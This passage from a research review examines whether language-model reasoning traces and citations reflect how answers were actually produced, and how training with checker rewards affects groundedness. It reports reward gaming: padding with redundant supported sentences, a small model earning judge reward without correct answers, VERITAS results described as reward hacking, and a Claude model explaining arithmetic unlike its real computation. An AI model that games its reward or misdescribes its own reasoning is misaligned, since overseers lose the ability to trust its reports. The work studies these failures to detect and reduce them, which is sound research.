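The annotators could not see what had produced the answers, so they relied on signs in the text, most often missing steps and one-sided arguments. In one example, the question asks for the surname of a man called Bernie who became famous for a controversial act in the mid-1980s. The model correctly answers "Goetz", after a badly garbled account of the incident. The annotators judged this trace unfaithful because it gives no reason for the final choice, not because the account is false. This follows their instructions, but a gap in the argument is weak evidence that the model decided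 in some other way. If a model had copied its answer but written a sound derivation, the annotators would probably have judged the trace faithful.

The annotators' reported agreement is high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but it was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

Shen and colleagues compared these labels with eleven automatic detectors. Some detectors edit the trace and treat it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Others have a judge model read the trace. The table gives Cohen's kappa for five of the detectors on two sets of questions, averaged over the four models.

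| Detector | Logic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Remove steps | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Cut the trace short | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Judge looks for errors in each step | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Judge assesses the faithfulness of the whole trace | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The judge that looks for errors agreed less with the annotators than the judge that assesses faithfulness, which is expected if faithful traces can contain errors. On the logic questions, tests that remove steps or cut the trace short did no better than chance.

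Shen and colleagues conclude that judge models are the best detectors, but the comparison favours them because the faithfulness judge is given the same text as the annotators and much the same definitions. The editing tests measure how the model behaves, which the annotators never observed, so when a test and a label conflict, either could be wrong. A fairer comparison would use traces where researchers already know what caused the answer, for instance because they planted a hint that changed it.

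### Removing or altering the cited passage

When a model cites a passage, researchers can ask both whether the passage supports the claim and whether the model used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) treats a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. In the Mara Lind example, researchers could test this by deleting the sentence about 2015 and running the model again. If it still answers "six years", it did not need that sentence. Changing 2015 to 2012 would be more informative. A model that uses the date should then answer "nine years", while one that copies the colleague's note would still answer "six".

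In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) measured how changing one passage affects a model's answer. The models received five passages for each question and reported their answer, their confidence, a brief rationale and the passages they had used. Jain and Vedam then removed one passage, replaced it with an unhelpful one, or added a second copy of it. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model reported using and that the dataset lists as supporting the answer. The table shows the share of HotpotQA questions answered correctly.

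| Condition | Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5% | 69% |
| One passage removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| One passage replaced | 27.0% | 49% |
| One passage duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

In a separate run with no passages, Qwen-3 answered 22 percent of the questions correctly, so removing one well-chosen passage eliminated most of the benefit of providing passages. This is good evidence that the models use such passages in general. It is weaker evidence about any particular explanation, because Jain and Vedam did not test whether the rationale describes how the model used the passages.

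The audit in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* also blacks out the cited passages, but it reruns the checker instead of the model that wrote the reasoning. If p₁ and p₀ are the checker's probabilities with and without those passages, and o is the confidence the claim has to justify, the claim passes if

D(p₁ ‖ p₀) ≥ D(o ‖ p₀)

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a yes-or-no verdict. For example, if p₀ is 0.05 and o is 0.9, the claim needs 3.4 bits. If p₁ is only 0.6, the passages supply 1.7 bits and the claim fails.

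If p₁ and o are both greater than p₀, D grows with its first argument, so the claim passes exactly when p₁ is at least o, and the blackout has no effect on the verdict. The blackout matters mainly for claims that the checker would rate as probable without the passages, such as well-known facts. In a test on reading-comprehension questions, the checker's average probability without any evidence was about 4 percent, so for most claims the audit probably did little more than check whether p₁ reached o.

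The audit worked fairly well as a warning of wrong answers. On those questions, only 21 percent of the traces passed, and 83 percent of those had the right answer, compared with 62 percent of the traces that failed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* acknowledges that a model could pass with a justification it made up after choosing its answer, so the audit does not establish faithfulness.

Other experiments try to make a model cite a document other than the one its statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) inserted a statement from the model's answer into unrelated documents, and the model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases (12 percent). The altered documents did support the statement, since they now contained it, which weakens this evidence.

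Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added only four words to a passage. In one example, a model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still there. Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages.

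Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which slightly overstates the result. If a citation moves when someone plants matching words, that shows the model sometimes chooses citations by their wording, but the original citation could still have pointed to the passage the model used.

### Unnatural inputs and redundant evidence

Deleting a step can leave a text that the model would never have written. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may then behave unpredictably, so its answer could change because the text is odd rather than because the step mattered. The risk is smaller when the edited text still reads naturally, as it would if the edit only changed Mara Lind's joining date.

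A control run also helps show whether the edit caused the result. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages they had chosen because the original answers already cited them for a different sentence. The new answers cited these passages 79 to 90 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, so the planted words had not attracted any additional citations. Without that comparison, the 79 to 90 percent could look like strong evidence of unfaithful citations. For sentence removal, a comparable control would be to reword the sentence without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the answer as often as deletion does, the sentence's content is probably not the cause.

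An unchanged answer can be misleading too, because the model may have had more than one way to reach it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that computes the square root of 144. After someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12, which it may remember. Jain and Vedam found this kind of redundancy in a test on 51 questions with two supporting passages each. For 13.7 percent of the questions, removing either passage alone did not change the answer, but removing both made it wrong. A test that removed one passage at a time would have classed both passages as unnecessary for these questions.

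Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain their results, but they misread an inequality. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, they reason that deleting one step can block at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1 percent on film reviews, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. The inequality actually gives a maximum of 1,000. Two routes would be enough to explain the result, because if a deletion blocks one, the model can still reach the same answer by the other.

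With a suitable control, a changed answer is good evidence that the model relied on the edited part. An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model ignored that part or could reach the same result another way. Removing steps in pairs can reveal some of these alternative routes, but even a ten-step trace has 45 pairs to test.

Examining a model's internals can reveal processes that editing its text cannot isolate. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Those steps are correct, so checking them would not reveal that the explanation omits the lookup. Detailed methods like this require access to the model's internals and are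 difficult to apply to large models.

### How often researchers treat reasoning as an explanation

To find out how widely researchers rely on reasoning traces, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers, based on excerpts, into five levels, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the trace for safety or deployment.

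It placed 217 papers (21.7 percent) in the top two levels, where a method or safety argument would fail if the traces did not reflect the model's computation. Examples include diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning and calling a system safe because its reasoning is visible. Another 15.2 percent of the papers presented traces to people as explanations without basing a method or safety argument on them. The share that relied on traces was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots and vehicles (14 of 37), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13). The overall share did not fall over the period.

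The overall figure of 21.7 percent is probably too high. One of the researchers classified a random sample of 100 papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had put ten papers in the top two levels that the researcher did not, and the researcher judged that nine of those ten made no claim about interpretability. At the overall rate, GPT-4o would have placed about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, so the researcher may have confirmed only about half of them. Most of the disputed papers used reasoning traces as part of a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that the traces explained the model.

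## Training models to write grounded reasoning

Researchers can also use a checker's verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and a scoring rule gives each response a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. For reasoning models, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a right answer also reinforces any unsupported steps that came before it.

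Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, try to prevent hallucinated reasoning steps with FaithRL, a training method that rewards or penalizes each sentence of the reasoning, rather than each atomic claim.

### How much was grounded before training

Nie and colleagues first tested small reasoning models on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked each answer and each sentence of reasoning against the article. Sentences that stated no facts, such as "Wait, I need to think", could not fail this check. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters.

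| | DeepSeek 1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Traces with every sentence grounded | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Traces with every key step grounded | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Unsupported sentences when the answer was right | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| Unsupported sentences when the answer was wrong | 40.6% | 19.7% |

The 6 percent figure is the share of traces in which every sentence passes. If 79 percent of sentences pass and failures are independent, a 12-sentence trace passes only 6 percent of the time. The judge also saw each sentence without the question or the surrounding sentences, so it may have failed some only because a pronoun was unclear or because they drew on an earlier step.

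Many sentences in a trace have little to do with the answer, so the study also identified the key steps. It masked each sentence in turn to find the one whose absence most reduced the probability of the model's answer, then repeated the process for that sentence, and so on back to the article. Counting only key steps raised the share of the smaller model's traces that were grounded from 6 to 39.1 percent. But when the answer was right, 19.3 percent of key steps were unsupported, close to the 21.0 percent for all sentences, so most of the increase probably comes from having fewer steps to check.

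Nie and colleagues argue that unsupported steps are harmful even when the answer is right. For each such case, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the same article that exploited the mistaken step. They kept only the question in each group that the DeepSeek model had got wrong most often. The model gave unsupported answers to 59.5 percent of the final set, but because of this selection, the figure does not estimate how often such a mistake would matter in ordinary use.

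### Rewarding sentences and restarting the trace

During training, FaithRL uses a small specialized checker, HHEM-2.1, to judge whether the source supports each sentence. If the final answer is wrong, every word of the response gets a reward of −1, even in supported sentences, so a model cannot earn reward by quoting the source accurately and then answering wrongly. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets +1, minus any penalties for repetition, and each unsupported sentence gets −1.

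FaithRL also restarts traces that go wrong. Suppose a model writes about the nurse Mara Lind: "Lind joined the clinic in 2015. It closed its night ward in 2021 because of budget cuts. So she had worked there for six years." The checker rejects the second sentence, so FaithRL keeps the first, has the model write a new continuation from there, and trains on both versions. If the original gets a total reward of R and the new version gets R′, the shared opening in effect receives their average, (R + R′)/2. Relative to that average, the old continuation receives −(R′ − R)/2 and the new one +(R′ − R)/2, which assigns the difference in reward to the part where the two versions differ. For the DeepSeek model, the new continuation got a higher reward than the old one 83 percent of the time.

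The restarts seem to be essential. Averaged over five sets of questions, the DeepSeek model's answers were grounded 66.2 percent of the time before training and 79.8 percent after it. Without restarts, the figure after training was only 67.2 percent, although accuracy still rose from 44.9 to 54.3. (Accuracy here means word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

### Supported sentences that add nothing

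If a model is rewarded for every supported sentence, it can increase its reward by writing more of them. Nie and colleagues saw this, for example, when a model was asked which of two films, *Wild City* or *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier. The model repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed the first and Henri Colpi the second, and that this "aligns with" the information provided. It gave Lam's date of birth, but presented the dates of Colpi's life as the period when he was active, and never compared the two men's ages. Easy claims can also inflate a verification rate without any training, but here the reward made the model more likely to write them.

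They therefore added a penalty for redundant sentences. An embedding model finds the earlier sentence that most resembles the new one. If their similarity is above 0.9 and the new sentence is supported, its reward is

1 − 0.2 × L

where L is the number of sentences so far, including the new one, that have repeated that same earlier sentence. The first repetition earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and later ones nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated strings of words.

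Counting repetitions of one particular sentence leaves a loophole. If each paraphrase resembles the previous one more than the original, L never rises above 1 and every sentence still earns 0.8. Unlike V-information, which measures progress towards the answer, the penalty measures only similarity to earlier text, so it doesn't penalize a supported fact that is new but irrelevant.

The DeepSeek model's average accuracy was 62.3 with the penalty and 61.1 without it, and its share of grounded answers was 79.8 percent with the penalty and 77.9 percent without it. These gains are small, and accuracy on HotpotQA was slightly higher without the penalty. The penalty was meant to remove padding, but the comparison covers only the answers and does not measure how much padding was removed.

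Another way to discourage padding is to reward the model for selecting enough evidence to answer the question. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to restate facts from a long context inside marked passages of their reasoning. The model earns one reward when the restated text matches the supporting facts listed in the dataset, and another when a second model, GPT-4o, reaches the right answer from the restated text alone. The table gives the average accuracy, again measured by word overlap, on five sets of questions about long documents.

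| Rewards used | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Format and right answer | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| The same, plus matching the supporting facts | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| All of these, plus enough evidence to answer | 55.3 | 58.4 |

Rewarding matches with the source helped on average only when the model also had to restate enough to answer the question. The differences are only a point or two, but they fit the idea that groundedness and informativeness need separate rewards. The fully trained 4B model restated about 9 facts per trace, down from 25 before training, and its restatements matched the annotated evidence more closely.

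### Rewarding only the answer

Nie and colleagues also trained models with a reward for right answers alone, to see what the sentence rewards contributed. On NewsQA, this raised the DeepSeek model's share of grounded answers from 67.4 to 74.3 percent, but its reasoning became less grounded as training went on. They attribute this decline to the reward reinforcing traces that contained unsupported steps but happened to end in the right answer.

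This is plausible, but the model's average accuracy over the five sets of questions fell from 44.9 to 38.7, although it had been trained only to produce right answers. Something other than the choice of reward may have gone wrong. The improvement in grounded answers was also specific to this model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same training lowered the share of grounded answers on NewsQA from 92.0 to 81.7 percent.

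FaithRL did better. On NewsQA, the DeepSeek model's share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0 to 7.5 percent when the answer was right, and from 40.6 to 13.9 percent when it was wrong. The unsupported share of key steps behind right answers fell from 19.3 to 5.0 percent, which would be hard to achieve just by adding easy sentences elsewhere. Models that started at a higher level benefited less. Across the five sets of questions, Qwen3-1.7B's share of grounded answers rose from 90.1 to 91.5 percent, and its accuracy rose from 69.3 to 73.7.

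Model judges produced all these groundedness scores. The largest model Nie and colleagues trained had 1.7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models may make different mistakes and exploit the reward in different ways.

### Reasoning about search results

A model that searches for information while it reasons can lose touch with its sources at several points. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score three of them separately:

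- whether the reasoning after a search uses what the search returned,
- whether each search follows from the reasoning before it,
- whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

The first score comes closest to measuring groundedness. For the third, a program checks only whether the answer's wording appears in the last piece of reasoning, so it can pass an answer that the reasoning mentions but does not justify, and fail one that the reasoning supports in different words.

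They applied these scores to Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with rewards for right answers. On HotpotQA, its reasoning made proper use of the search results only 56 percent of the time, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A version with an additional reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate but scored only 24 percent. It often went straight from one set of results to the next search without discussing what it had found, and kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

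VERITAS, the training method in the same study, starts with a reward for a right answer (with a weight of 1) and adds smaller rewards for using the search results (0.05) and for answers that appear in the reasoning (0.02). Zhou and colleagues measured a separate search score but did not reward it because it was already high. Calling a large judge model throughout training would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its verdicts matched 91 of 100 labels that one of the researchers assigned by hand.

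The table shows averages over seven sets of questions. Both VERITAS versions shown were trained only with rewards for right answers and for using search results.

| | Right answers | Reasoning uses search results |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| VERITAS, new reward introduced gradually | 44.7% | 69.7% |
| VERITAS, new reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |

In the gradual version, the new reward was absent for the first pass through the training data and then increased over the next half pass. When the reward was used from the start, the model scored higher on groundedness but gave fewer right answers than with the gradual version. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, which may be too harsh. The model was still about as accurate as Search-R1, and a higher score with lower accuracy does not by itself show that it exploited the checker. It may have become more careful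 about its sources at the expense of exploring other ways to find answers. Reading a sample of the traces would help distinguish these explanations.

A more serious problem is that the model that supplied the reward also produced the scores in the last column. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no part in the training, scored only the existing models, not the VERITAS ones. The gains from 60.8 to 69.7 and 76.6 percent therefore show that training increased the reward, but not how much improvement an independent judge would have found. The gains were also uneven. With the gradual version, the score rose from 76 to 93 percent on Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, but only from 34.9 to 35.4 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not.

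### Whether groundedness costs accuracy

A model that must stay close to its sources might give fewer right answers, because it can no longer take shortcuts. Liu and colleagues tested this with CRAFT, a training method for questions that require facts from several documents. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons with citations and then answers. It earns separate rewards for correct formatting, choosing the right documents and giving the right answer. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gives another reward based on the hybrid score mentioned earlier, which covers the plan and citations as well as groundedness.

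The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model. A trace passes if the judge finds it consistent overall.

| | Before training | Trained without the judge's reward | Trained with all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, right answers | 35.8% | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| MuSiQue, traces that passed | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA, right answers | 56.5% | 62.5% | 64.1% |
| HotpotQA, traces that passed | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
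| 2WikiMultiHopQA, right answers | 57.9% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, traces that passed | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

There was no trade-off for this model. But the judge's reward added only between 1.5 and just over 2 percentage points to each figure. Most of the improvement came from the other rewards, including one for choosing the right documents.

A simpler version of CRAFT, without a plan or a list of documents, allows a cleaner comparison with the answer-only training in FaithRL's experiments. When Liu and colleagues rewarded this version only for formatting and right answers, the share of traces that passed rose from 76.5 to 81.7 percent on MuSiQue and from 86.7 to 91.3 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but fell from 93.7 to 93.0 percent on HotpotQA. So rewarding answers alone does not always make reasoning less grounded. The starting model, trace length and format could all affect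 the outcome.

The smallest CRAFT model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a very different result. In the same simple format, 5 to 14 percent of its traces passed before training, depending on the dataset. After training with the judge's reward, 85 to 92 percent passed, but the model got no answers exactly right. It was capable of more, since it got between 24 and 37 percent right after training when it had to give only an answer. CRAFT gives the judge's reward even when the answer is wrong, so the model could earn it without solving the problem. FaithRL removes this incentive because a wrong answer cancels all credit for supported sentences.

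Formatting can also make the score too low. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with a plan but no list of documents answered 32 to 55 percent of questions correctly, yet only 1 to 27 percent of its traces passed. This is probably because only 16 percent of its responses had the required format.

### What a higher rate shows after training against a checker

Training can raise a verification rate by making more claims grounded or by making the checker's mistakes more favourable. Suppose that 80 percent of a model's claims are supported both before and after training. Before training, the checker accepts 90 percent of the supported claims and rejects 70 percent of the unsupported ones, so it reports a rate of

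0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78 percent

During training, the model learns to copy the source's wording wherever it can. The checker now accepts 98 percent of the supported claims, because they look familiar, but rejects only 30 percent of the unsupported ones, for the same reason. It reports

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 92 percent

although the share of supported claims has not changed. The numbers are invented, but the risk is real, since Godbole and Jia found that checkers rely heavily on word overlap. Correcting the second rate with the sensitivity and specificity measured before training would make it worse, not better.

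Evaluating with a different judge from the one used in training reduces this risk. FaithRL takes its rewards from HHEM-2.1 and its final scores from Qwen3-32B, which makes its results more convincing than those of VERITAS. However, two judges can share a weakness, such as a preference for copied wording.

The choice of training checker can determine whether training helps. Nie and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B as the training checker instead of HHEM-2.1. According to the same final judge, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that were grounded fell from 90.1 percent before training to 83.4 percent after, whereas it had risen to 91.5 percent with HHEM-2.1. For Qwen3-0.6B, the share fell from 81.3 to about 76 percent with Qwen3-8B as the checker. They had also compared HHEM-2.1 with human labels on 200 responses by the DeepSeek model, and found a precision of 86 percent and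 a recall of 83 percent. Those responses were written before training, so the figures don't measure how accurate the checker is once a model has learned to satisfy it.

Human labels on the trained model's own output are better evidence, and Liu and colleagues collected some. Two annotators judged 500 traces by the trained 7B model on MuSiQue. On the question of whether the cited documents supported the reasoning, their verdicts compare with the judge's as follows:

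| | Humans found support | Humans found no support |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found support | 375 | 25 |
| Judge found no support | 17 | 83 |

After training, the judge passed 80 percent of the 7B model's traces and the humans passed 78 percent, so the model's high score probably did not come mainly from exploiting the judge's errors, even though the same judge had supplied the reward. But the judge passed 25 of the 108 traces that the humans rejected, a high error rate for anyone trying to find the remaining faults. There are no human labels for the model before training, so the sample cannot confirm how much it improved. Human labels for the 0.5B model would also be useful, because a gap between the judge and the humans seems much more likely there.

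Rising accuracy is another useful sign because it rules out the kind of failure seen in the 0.5B model, which got high scores without getting any answers right. It does not show that the reasoning produced the answers, because a model could get better at both answering and writing supported explanations without one depending on the other.

### Whether trained models use their reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this dependence by intervention. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answers. To measure *causal importance*, they cut the trace short after each token (a word or part of a word) and recorded how probable the model's final answer was at that point. If p_k is the probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after the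 whole trace of T tokens, the score is

(1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here for whether the model gives that answer or not. If the answer is equally probable wherever they cut, the score is zero.

The second measure, *sufficiency*, uses a verifier model, GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the trace and prompted the verifier to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. A trace is sufficient if the verifier gives the same answer both times. They call this a lenient test because a trace can pass without containing every step.

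Training made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means cutting the trace short made little difference. On one task, Llama 3.2-3B, a model from another family, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

Cutting a trace short has the drawbacks described earlier in this report, and this score has another. A model that works out the answer in its first few sentences and spends the rest of the trace checking it would also score low, even if those first sentences were essential. But a second experiment gives stronger evidence that the model could do without its reasoning where the scores were low. Yu and colleagues trained the model again without letting it write any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had been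 below 0.15, it did about as well as before, averaging 5 percentage points higher. On the other tasks, the model that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

Answer rewards did not always have this effect. Causal importance and sufficiency both tended to rise on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. One explanation is that the model learned to use its reasoning when it could not solve the problems otherwise.

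Two remedies worked. The first, used on eight tasks with low scores, was to train the model on a stronger model's worked explanations, but not on the answers, before reinforcement learning. With 64 of these examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without any. The second was to add one of the two scores to the reward, which improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same.

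When a score is part of the reward, a rise in that score is weak evidence of better reasoning. A model could raise its causal importance score just by delaying the decisive step until the end of the trace. But causal importance also rose in runs that rewarded sufficiency and not causal importance. This suggests that training a model to write reasoning that others can follow may also make it depend more on that reasoning. The gains in sufficiency also remained under a stricter test that removed restatements of the question from the trace, so the model could not score well by copying the question.

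This is the only study in this section that tested the trained models by intervening on their reasoning, and it did not measure groundedness. FaithRL masked sentences only to find the key steps. VERITAS and CRAFT include no such test, and Liu and colleagues state that their score does not show how the model computed its answer.

Jin and colleagues instead changed the input, testing their REFACT models on passages altered to contradict well-known facts. On questions that needed a single fact, Qwen3-4B gave the passage's answer 69.0 percent of the time after training, up from 51.9 percent, and the original fact 11.6 percent of the time, down from 17.1 percent. The trained model therefore relied more on the passage, but the test does not show whether its answers also depended on the facts it restated.
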